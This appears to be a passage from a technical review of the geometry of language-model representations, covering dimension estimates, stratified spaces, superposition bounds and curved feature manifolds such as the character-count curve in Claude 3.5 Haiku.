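A stronger statement than the lemma holds for smooth sets. If Tʷ is a connected smooth manifold within the space of embedding sequences, then T must be a smooth manifold too. The map that keeps the first token of each sequence and replaces the others with fixed tokens is smooth, sends Tʷ onto a copy of T, and leaves every point of that copy in place. By a standard theorem, the image of such a map is a smooth manifold. A crossing in T therefore makes Tʷ non-smooth at every length, not just at every other length. Bing's example does not contradict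 this, because its product with a line is a manifold only in the looser, topological sense.

Neither version shows that context fails inside a network. Robinson and colleagues caution that the sequences in Tʷ consist of embeddings looked up one at a time, before any layer has combined them. Attention can then give "bank" a different hidden state in a sentence about rivers than in one about money, so a singularity in the set of input sequences does not determine the shape of the set of hidden states in later layers.

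Their Theorem 2 assumes that T lies within a manifold of dimension d, that each embedding has ℓ coordinates, and that a researcher collects m response tokens to a prompt of w tokens. If m is greater than 2wd/ℓ and no greater than w, then a generic transformer maps Tʷ into the output without tearing it or merging distinct points. A suitable m exists only if d is less than half of ℓ. If d is Mistral's small-radius dimension of 48, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would require at least 24 response tokens. Pythia also meets the condition on d. GPT-2 narrowly fails it, since twice 389 is more than its 768 coordinates, and Llemma fails it by a wide margin.

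This theorem covers only the generic case. Its proof uses a result by Robinson, Dey and Kushner, in which a property is generic if it holds on a set of smooth functions that contains an intersection of countably many open, dense sets. Transformers are a small family among all smooth functions, and a trained transformer is only one of them, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about a particular model. The result by Robinson, Dey and Kushner also varies only the last token of a prompt, and the extension to all w tokens relies on a brief remark about enlarging the dimension.

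Robinson, Dey and Kushner also tested Llemma by appending each of its 32,016 tokens to a fixed prefix and recording the three highest probabilities at each of 30 response positions. From these 90 numbers per token, they recovered local dimensions of around 10, close to the larger-radius dimension of the embedding table. This is good evidence that the table's geometry affects the output. But they checked only the dimension, and the corners that suggested a stratified space were no longer clearly visible.

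Even if a singularity reached the output, the model would not have to be unstable there. The map in Theorem 2 is continuous, so a small enough change in the input embeddings produces a small change in the output probabilities. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will give less stable responses, but they leave the experiment to future work. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) restates their result more strongly, as showing that the layers preserve the types of singularity in the embedding table and that these correspond to words with several meanings.

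### Tests on hidden states

*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* applies the counting method to activations that a network computes from images. The network controls an agent that collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. Its developers ran 250 games, which gave about 4,500 frames, and examined the first of the network's two transformer blocks. Local dimensions fell into four clusters between 6 and 21. Dimension was typically low at the start of a game and in frames with few spotlights, and high in crowded frames. It also rose around the moments when the agent collected a coin.

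For four of the eight frames whose curves the paper plots, the slope falls and then rises, which is inconsistent with a fiber bundle. These are judgements by eye, without significance tests. The choice of neighbourhood also affects the estimated dimension, which reached 45 with a fixed range of radii. Frames from the same game also follow one another closely, so they are not an even, independent sample. The study shows that situations differ in local complexity, but the evidence for singularities is weaker here than for token embeddings.

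The same paper proves that for any piecewise-linear growth curve that never decreases and has whole-number slopes, some stratified space produces that curve at one of its points. Neighbour counts can therefore be evidence against a manifold but hardly against a stratified space, so it is not surprising if a stratified space fits better.

For language models, the evidence from hidden states is mixed. Mabrok regards intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 22 as confirming his manifold hypothesis, but a stratified space could give the same averages. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) cites studies in which local dimension varies strongly among hidden states in context, and builds a theory of meaning on stratified spaces. This variation suggests that the hidden states don't form a single manifold, but noise and uneven density would also make the estimates vary on a true manifold.

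*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* assumes only that the representations form manifolds within small neighbourhoods. This allows the dimension to differ between distant groups of words, but the assumption still fails where parts of the set truly cross, because no neighbourhood of a crossing point is small enough to be a manifold.

Hidden states allow a check that the embedding table doesn't, because researchers can run more text to collect more states around any given one. As the sample becomes denser, a slope change caused by curvature or a nearby fold should disappear below some fixed radius. Near a true crossing, slope changes should keep appearing at ever smaller radii for states closer to the crossing. None of these studies ran this check on a language model.

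## How can activations be low-dimensional and still hold many nearly orthogonal features?

Mabrok estimates that the intrinsic dimension of hidden states is 1 to 3 percent of the number of coordinates, whereas superposition requires more feature directions than coordinates. For example, a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states might use 100,000 feature directions even though the intrinsic dimension of those states is only about 50. Both can be true because intrinsic dimension counts the independent ways a state can change slightly, while near-orthogonality depends on how many linear dimensions the full set of activations spans.

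### Why measures of dimension disagree

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic and linear dimensions of the same hidden states. They ran sets of 10,000 short word sequences through Pythia models of different widths and kept the last token's state at each layer. The intrinsic dimension was around 10 regardless of width. The linear dimension, measured as the number of PCA directions needed to hold 99% of the variance, grew in proportion to the width and was on the order of 1,000 in the larger models.

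The intrinsic dimension estimate comes from TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each state to its two nearest neighbours. If states fill d dimensions evenly, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d). That is 2 on a line, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred, so ratios close to 1 give a high estimate. TwoNN is a local measure, whereas the PCA count depends on the spread of all the states.

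Bending makes a set's global dimension larger than its local dimension, as in the rippled curve from the first section. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) gives a larger example, a toy network whose hidden states depend on eight underlying numbers. Local PCA finds an intrinsic dimension of 7 to 8, but the hidden states span 40 linear dimensions because a nonlinear layer bends the set. In a control with only one layer, the local dimension is 62 and the global dimension is 64.

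Separate clusters have the same effect without any bending. A cloud of 100 flat five-dimensional patches, each with its own position and orientation, has a local dimension of 5 but can span 599 dimensions: 99 for the patches' centres and 500 for the directions within them. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares TwoNN with the 99% PCA count for the attention heads of image-processing transformers. The gap between the two widens towards the output, which the paper treats as a sign of increasing nonlinearity. Clusters could also widen the gap, so it does not measure curvature.

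Even two global measures of dimension can disagree when a few directions have much more variance than the rest. The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one PCA direction. If D directions have equal variance and the rest have none, it equals D. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because the large direction counts for more than the small ones. With one direction of variance 100 and 99 of variance 1, the participation ratio is only 3.9, but it takes 99 directions to hold 99% of the variance. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* reports that variance is commonly concentrated along a few directions in language models, so a low participation ratio there does not rule out many weaker directions.

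Sampling too few states also lowers the measured participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive an approximate formula for this bias in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. For P states of similar length with all their coordinates recorded, the reciprocal of the measured ratio is about 1/P plus the reciprocal of the true ratio. With 500 states, a true ratio of 500 would be measured as about 250. Their corrected estimator leaves out the terms that pair an input with itself, and it gave stable results on a language model's activations as the sample size changed.

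Neighbour-based estimates of dimension tend to be too low when samples are small and too high when the data are noisy. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, note that with realistic amounts of data these estimates often level off at around 6 or 7. When they added noise to synthetic data with 500 coordinates and only a few underlying variables, the estimate from TwoNN, a neighbour-based method, tended to follow the number of coordinates rather than the number of variables.

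Noise in many coordinates raises the dimension estimate because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. For example, suppose a state in a ten-dimensional set has its two nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 1.07. If noise adds 4 to both squared distances, the ratio of the distances falls from 1.07 to 1.015, and the dimension estimated from that ratio rises from 10 to about 47.

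### Do the estimators recover a true dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the usual estimates do not track intrinsic dimension. They prove that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, cannot raise the dimension of a set. Most network layers are Lipschitz maps, yet the estimates rise through the early layers before falling later. A consistent bias could not explain the rise, because it would preserve the order of the layers by dimension. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, the estimates also rise for photographs from a single category, so the rise does not come from mixing categories.

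This argument is weaker for language models, where Schulte and Rügamer used the last token's state from each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. Attention adds information from earlier tokens at every layer, so the last token's new state depends on more than its old state. The set of last-token states could therefore gain dimensions without contradicting the theorem, which would apply to the states of all the prompt's tokens taken together.

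Schulte and Rügamer make another argument that does cover language models. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero in the strict mathematical sense, so any positive estimate is wrong in that sense. The same would be true of any positive estimate for text, so the useful conclusion is that the dimension of a language model's states is meaningful only at a stated scale.

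Scale may also reconcile the image results with the theorem. The theorem concerns the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods, while TwoNN measures dimension at the spacing of the sample. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball is two-dimensional up close, but points sampled a few centimetres apart would appear to fill three dimensions. A layer can crumple a set in the same way, so a rising estimate may accurately describe the set at the sample's spacing.

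In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise to the distances between states. In the early layers, the distances to the nearest and the 64th-nearest neighbour grow by similar amounts, so their ratios move towards 1, as in the noise example. The states also get longer, but this can't fully explain the rise, because multiplying every state by the same factor doesn't change the ratios.

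The estimates also follow the von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting them as reflecting this spread. This interpretation works for comparing layers of one model. It fits less well with Lee and colleagues' comparison of models of different widths, in which the linear dimension grew with width but the TwoNN estimate did not. However, entropy gives less weight to directions with little variance than a 99% PCA count does, so it may have grown less than the linear dimension.

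### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit?

At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in 4,096 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way. For two random unit vectors in d dimensions, the cosine typically has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096.

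A set of 100,000 vectors has about five billion pairs, and some will be closer than is typical. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) prove in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the largest cosine among n random unit vectors approaches √(1 − n^(−4/d)) when d grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. For 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this gives a cosine of about 0.1, so even the closest pair is about 84 degrees apart. In 200 dimensions, it gives a cosine of about 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees.

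The number of directions that fit depends heavily on how much overlap is allowed. As a general rule, it can grow exponentially with ε²d, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the largest cosine allowed between any two directions (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). In 4,096 dimensions, tens of thousands of random directions fit when the limit is 0.1, and more than 10¹⁸ fit when it is 0.2.

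Carefully arranged vectors can be closer to orthogonal than random ones, but only up to a point. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the Welch bound, by which any n unit vectors in d dimensions include a pair whose cosine has an absolute value of at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For 100,000 vectors, this minimum is 0.015 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.071 in 200. For some combinations of n and d, no arrangement reaches the bound.

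A low linear dimension therefore restricts superposition. If 200 directions held essentially all of a layer's variance, the features that contribute to its states would have to share those 200 dimensions. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't impose this limit, because a path through the tips of all 100,000 feature vectors has intrinsic dimension 1 and still reaches every feature's direction.

High cosines between hidden states are also compatible with nearly orthogonal features. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine of around 0.8 between last-token states in Pythia, compared with 0.2 in Llama and Mistral. A constant vector shared by every state would be enough to produce 0.8 if it were twice as long as the part that varies. The superposition hypothesis is about the angles between feature directions, and adding a shared vector to every state doesn't change those angles.

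### Fifty active features out of 100,000

In the model that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse, a hidden state is a sum of a few feature vectors, h = x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ, where at most k of the strengths x are above zero. Suppose there are 100,000 features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 50 are active at a time. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has established how many features a real model has or how many are active at a time.

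For any fixed choice of 50 features, the states produced by varying their strengths form a flat 50-dimensional piece. There are about 10¹⁸⁵ such choices, so the full set of states is a union of that many pieces. A finite union has the dimension of its largest piece, which here is 50. But the pieces point in different directions and together span all 4,096 dimensions. If the features vary independently and are equally common and strong, the participation ratio of the full set is about 3,930. Chun and colleagues' formula gives about 2,820 for a sample of 10,000 states.

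The set's intrinsic dimension is thus 1.2% of the number of coordinates, within the range that Mabrok reported, although no part of the set is curved. The set is a stratified space rather than a manifold, because tens of thousands of pieces meet at each edge. The state reaches an edge when the strength of one active feature falls to zero, leaving 49 active features, and any of the other 99,951 could then become active.

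The arrangement is useful to a network only if later layers can tell which features are active. The simplest way is to take the dot product of the state with a feature's direction. If all active strengths are 1, the result is 1 plus interference from the other features when the feature is active, and interference alone when it is inactive. In 4,096 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of √50/64, or 0.11. A threshold of 0.6 then misclassifies any feature in about one state in a hundred. In 200 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 11,500 inactive features would pass the same threshold.

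These error rates are for random sets of active features. The worst sets are much harder to recover, because the slight overlaps between 50 active features and the same inactive one can add up to a false signal. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove recovery for random sets of up to on the order of d/log n active features, which is about 360 in this example. For the worst-case sets with random directions, they guarantee recovery only up to on the order of √(d/log n), or about 19. Both figures leave out unknown constants.

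Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover every possible set of k active features out of m if the network can read them with a nonlinear method. If it must read each feature with a single dot product, it needs close to k² log m. For 50 active features out of 100,000, these expressions come to about 380 and 29,000, again without the constants. The number of features that fit grows exponentially with d in both cases, but far fewer can be active at once when the network reads them with dot products.

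*From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits language-model activations with a more flexible model, a mixture of factor analysers, which divides the space into regions and gives each its own centre and low-dimensional subspace. This model is also low-dimensional locally and potentially high-dimensional globally, but a region's directions need not come from a list of features shared with other regions.

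### Why an estimate may differ from the number of active features

The figure of 50 holds only if the strength of each active feature varies continuously and independently of the others. If features can only be on or off, each choice of 50 gives a single point, and the intrinsic dimension is zero. If the strengths vary together, the dimension is between zero and 50. For example, a passage about Paris might activate features for France, capital cities and French names, which all become stronger as the text makes the subject clearer. If 10 underlying variables smoothly determine the strengths of all 50 features, the local dimension is at most 10, although the whole cloud can still span 4,096 dimensions.

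Experiments by Lee and colleagues are consistent with a link between dependence and dimension. They built sentences from 12 word categories and tied neighbouring words in groups of up to four, which left between 3 and 12 independent choices. After training, the models' intrinsic dimension reflected how many meaningful combinations the data allowed. Throughout training, the linear dimension reflected the superficial variety of the word sequences.

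A finite sample can also make the estimate too high. In the example of 50 independent features, 10,000 random states would almost certainly include no two with the same active set, and most pairs would share no active features. A state's nearest neighbour would usually lie on a different piece, and would often be nearest only because its vector was short. Almost all states would be about equally far away, so the ratio of the distances to the two nearest neighbours would be close to 1. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the TwoNN estimate would be about 100 by a rough calculation, twice the dimension of each piece. If features are only on or off, it would be several hundred, although the true dimension is zero.

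Measured values near 10 therefore do not look like the result of 50 equally strong features varying freely. Strong dependence between features could explain these values, or a few features could dominate the distances. Real text also repeats topics and phrases, so neighbouring states are more likely to share active features. All of these explanations are compatible with a total of 100,000 features or more.

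### Features with more than one dimension

The same account extends to features that span several dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* restates the superposition hypothesis so that a hidden state is a sum of a few terms Vᵢfᵢ. The low-dimensional vector fᵢ gives the value of feature i, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into a low-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Two subspaces are nearly orthogonal if the dot product of any unit vector in one with any unit vector in the other is at most δ in absolute value.

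The restated hypothesis also requires each feature to be irreducible, because otherwise any collection of unrelated features could count as one large feature. A feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as different dog breeds might. A circle of weekdays is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical coordinates depend on each other. A circle can still be written as a sum of two one-dimensional features, so the restated hypothesis is a stricter version of the original.

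Subspaces use up room somewhat faster than single directions do. For two random planes in d dimensions, the largest cosine between a vector in one and a vector in the other averages about 1.77/√d, which is still only 0.028 for d = 4,096. Engels and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how many nearly orthogonal subspaces fit in a given space.

An active feature can add more to the linear dimension than to the intrinsic dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows for this by letting a feature's subspace have more dimensions than its manifold. If 50 circular features are active and vary independently, the state moves on a 50-dimensional torus that spans 100 linear dimensions. Replacing one circle with a curve like the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves the intrinsic dimension at 50 but raises the span to about 104. Different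 combinations of active features produce different manifolds, which together can span the whole space. Curvature within features and the large number of possible combinations both widen the gap between local and linear dimension, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributes.

### Does superposition occur in real language models?

The packing and recovery results are theorems, and the difference between local and linear dimension has been measured. But it is still an assumption that real hidden states are sums of a few features from a much larger collection. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

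The clearest demonstration comes from small networks trained on artificial data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results generalize to real networks.

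In language models, token embeddings are easier to check than features because they are stored in a table. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared all pairs of token embeddings in dozens of open models and defined the tolerated overlap as the mean cosine plus two standard deviations. This overlap was below 0.1 in one group of models and above 0.2 in the other, where nearly all the models use the same table for input and output.

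Embeddings start out random, and random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score 0.03 on this measure. Low values therefore show mainly that training preserved the embeddings' initial near-orthogonality. Guha presents the extension from embeddings to features as a hypothesis.

He is also wrong to argue that features must be nearly orthogonal if they greatly outnumber the dimensions, as do the millions that researchers extracted from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, because any number of vectors can fit in a narrow cone. Garg and colleagues show that features can remain readable even when the directions that store them are highly correlated. Each feature must be read along a direction nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the others. For example, two features stored 30 degrees apart in a plane can both be read without error if each is read along a direction perpendicular to the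 one that stores the other.

Storing a feature is also easier than computing with it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) estimates that a network can store and compute with roughly d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, that is about 17 million features, which is far below the exponential packing limit but still thousands of times the number of dimensions.

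## Are single concepts represented along curved manifolds?

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the best-understood example of a single concept on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve, traced how the model builds and uses it, and changed the model's output by moving states along it. For most other concepts, the evidence is a plot, a linear prediction or a single kind of intervention.

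### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Old emails and source code often have line breaks at a fixed width, and a model trained on such text learns to predict them. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", does not fit, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model receives only tokens, which are not labeled with their length, and the text never states the line width. The model therefore has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

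Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line. Their first attempts to find the line's character count inside the model made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Using a learned dictionary of features, they then found ten that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two of these features are active, one weakening as the other strengthens, which suggested a continuous curve. When they averaged the hidden states for each count, the averages lay along a one-dimensional curve in a six-dimensional linear subspace.

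To test whether the model uses the curve, they deleted its main directions from the states at one early layer. This had a large effect on prediction only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they also subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for a different count. Making this swap within only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The swap is better evidence than the plot because it shows that later layers respond to the position along the curve, but it was tested on only one prompt.

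### How attention heads build and compare the curves

An attention head is the part of a layer that copies information between tokens. It computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier one, then copies most from the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query.

Several heads in the first layer build the character count together. Each attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head makes this switch after about four tokens. Since a token averages about four characters, the amount of attention still on the line break gives a rough count. The head's output also corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

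Each first-layer head on its own moves the state back and forth along a nearly straight line. But the heads switch at different points, so their sum moves first in one direction and then in another, which bends the path. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The states of the line-break tokens represent line width along a second curve. "Boundary heads" compare the two quantities by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that the query for a given count lines up with the key for a slightly larger width. The dot product is therefore largest when the line is nearly full. If both quantities lay along a single straight line, the dot product would be proportional to count times width, which has no peak where the two match.

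A linear map can do the twisting for the six-coordinate curve from the first section. Rotating the curve's first pair of coordinates by 10 degrees, the second pair by 20 and the third by 30 moves every point 10 degrees along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most loops with high curvature have no such linear map.

A single boundary head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left in the line as with 17, so the model uses sets of about three heads that peak at different distances from the end of the line. Their summed output differs clearly across all the distances. In the model's late layers, the space left and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When positions in real text are scored by this boundary, a randomly chosen line break scores higher than a randomly chosen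 position elsewhere 91% of the time.

This account also led to a successful prediction. Some counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it is a delimiter. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs that Gurnee and colleagues tried had only a moderate effect.

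### Why the curve ripples

Ideally, the state for each count would resemble the states for nearby counts and be perpendicular to all others. This is easy with 150 dimensions for 150 counts but impossible with six, because the squared cosine between 150 unit vectors in six dimensions must average at least 1/6 over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. If each vector closely resembled only its six neighbours on either side, those pairs and the self-pairs would contribute at most 0.09 to the average. The rest would have to come from more distant pairs, whose cosines would typically be about 0.3 in magnitude.

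Gurnee and colleagues simplify the problem of approximating the ideal pattern by placing the values on a circle, so that the desired similarity depends only on the distance between two values. The eigenvectors of the table of desired similarities are then waves: a constant, a sine and cosine that complete one cycle around the circle, a pair that completes two, and so on. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues, which are those with the fewest cycles if the desired peak is smooth.

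The slowest pair of waves alone gives a plain circle, on which neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. Adding faster waves, which are the ripples, separates the neighbours. Two points 10 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.985 on the plain circle and 0.93 on the six-coordinate curve, which adds waves of two and three cycles.

The drawback is that points far apart on the same curve can be more similar than points closer together. The cosine falls to −0.44 at 74 degrees, rises to just above zero at 127 degrees and ends at −0.33 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and find it in the cosines between Haiku's average states. The attention heads can still work despite ringing because they give most of their weight to the highest dot products.

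They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, so rippling does not depend on building the curve from waves. Neither argument proves that training optimises the same trade-off, but waves describe Haiku's curve well. The waves capture at most 10% less variance than the same number of PCA directions, which capture the most variance possible. Some of this gap arises because the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones.

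### Reproducing the curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and used linear regression to predict the count from each layer. They then applied PCA to the average states at the best layer.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the prediction | Variance of the averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
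| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The models that predict line breaks well show smooth curves, but these differ from Haiku's in two ways. The count is clearest in later layers, never in the first two, and three directions account for almost all of the variance, compared with six in Haiku. Model size does not explain which models can do the task. GPT-2 XL predicted only 20% of the line breaks, while the smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64%. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this difference mainly to training data.

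Their study did not intervene on the models, but Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did so with Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Deleting the three main directions at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while deleting three random directions did not.

They also trained the model to bring its states closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its output. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying just the cleaned-up helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The helix directions are necessary for the task, but most of the improvement came from changes outside them.

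*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B when the model is asked to write sentences of a given number of words. Three heads in one layer respond at different distances from the target length, as Haiku's boundary heads do. When the model has to infer the target from earlier strings of equal length, these heads' keys lie on a curve of target lengths, and their queries lie on a matching curve of current positions.

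The pattern does not extend to every ordered quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) studied bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. The averages for number size needed four or five directions and showed no clear order. For bracket depth, one direction held over 90% of the variance, and Bassi and Tomar count this as a one-dimensional manifold. But in the example they plot, depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical averages and depth 0 stands apart. Two clusters would also put most of the variance in one direction, so this is weak evidence of a curve.

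### Distance along a feature manifold

If a concept lies on a curve, distance along the curve may reflect how different two of its values are. Modell and colleagues give conditions under which it does. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between each pair, such as dates separated by a number of days. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that this direction changes continuously with the value. They also assume that the cosine similarity between the directions of two nearby values is a smooth function g(d²) that decreases from 1, and that the same function g applies across the whole feature.

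Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Replacing c with g(d²) shows that a short step d between values moves the state by about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many short steps gives their theorem that any path on the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path between values.

For the six-coordinate curve, with its points scaled to unit length, the cosine similarity g(d²) is about 1 − (7/3)d² for small angles d in radians, so each radian corresponds to a path of length 2.16. This rate is the same all the way round the curve, even where ringing makes distant values more similar again. Cosine similarity therefore gives the distance along the curve only by adding up the short distances between close neighbours.

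Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and dates in text embeddings from OpenAI, and on twentieth-century years in GPT-2. For dates, path lengths estimated from nearest-neighbour links correlated at 0.97 with the number of days apart. The result for colours was weaker. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, but the distances between them did not match the number of years apart, because recent years were more spread out.

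Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the stretch from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the stretch from 1900 to 1909. The new scale is plausible, since training text probably contains more about recent years, but it was chosen after the first scale failed. Any smooth curve without crossings can be relabelled so that path lengths are proportional to differences between labels, so the dates are a better test than the years.

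### Curves from word statistics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to how often words occur near each other. How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so April and June occur together about as often as September and November. Simple word-embedding models, which give each word one vector, learn the main eigenvectors of a table of these associations. When the entries depend only on how far apart the words are in a sequence such as the months of the year, the eigenvectors are waves, for the same reason as in the rippling argument.

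If the association fades exponentially with the gap, at a rate set by a constant σ, the nth wave's amplitude is proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)). Slow waves are the largest, so the months form a circle when plotted along the top two directions. The ripples appear only when a third direction is added to the plot. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of language models.

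The circle also remained after all the data on months occurring together was removed, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A set of seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the numbers "one" to "seventeen" were not.

This theory conflicts in one respect with that of Modell and colleagues. For nearby states, exponential similarity falls in proportion to d rather than d², so their squared separation also grows in proportion to d, as in a random walk. The path between two values would then get longer without limit as more values were added between them. Dropping the fast waves makes the curve smooth again, which may be why Modell and colleagues found that path lengths in text embeddings matched simple distances only after they discarded all but the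 first few PCA directions.

The proofs apply to word embeddings and do not cover the effects of context. In a language model, for example, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. The proofs also do not explain how the model represents the character count, which it has to compute from token lengths.

### The Manifold Probe

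Averaging works for the character count because every count has many examples. Release dates and places have few examples per value, and each hidden state also carries much other information. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) addresses this problem with the Manifold Probe. The method assumes that a hidden state is a sum φ(z) + η, where φ(z) is the point on the manifold for value z, and η is everything else, which is independent of z.

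An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed quantity, such as the year. The Manifold Probe instead searches for the smooth function of the year that a linear readout can predict best, then for the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For each function, a second regression finds the direction in which the hidden state moves as the function's value changes. The curve φ(z) is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its function.

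Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 works (songs, films and books) and 17,381 places in the United States, with half held out for testing. The best-predicted function of time was almost the year itself, so the curve has a strong straight component. Further functions of time roughly separated the decades, and the functions for places picked out many individual states. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, the first five functions of time at layer 16 had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works, so single works scatter widely around the curve.

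In the steering test, Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the state of the last token in the titles of 1,400 held-out works, for target years from 1950 to 2020. He measured the probability that the model would give a release year within two years of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and was gone by layer 20. The model still almost always answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

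This shows that the directions affect the answer, but the probe's independence assumption is doubtful here. Musical style changes with the decade, so the vector for 1985 may also carry information about synthesizers. Modell did not compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight line, so the test does not show that the bends matter.

### Could projection or averaging produce the curves?

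PCA plots can hide part of a curve's shape, and they can also make random data look like a smooth curve. Modell and colleagues show that weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, which look circular in two dimensions, weave through a third. If the average state for each count differed from the previous one by an independent random step in thousands of dimensions, the main PCA directions of this random walk would also be smooth waves, with three directions holding about 83% of the variance and six holding 91%. Haiku's 95% in six directions is not much higher, so neither that figure nor the twisting plot is strong evidence against a random walk. The 94 to 98% in three directions in most of the open models is harder to explain with a random walk.

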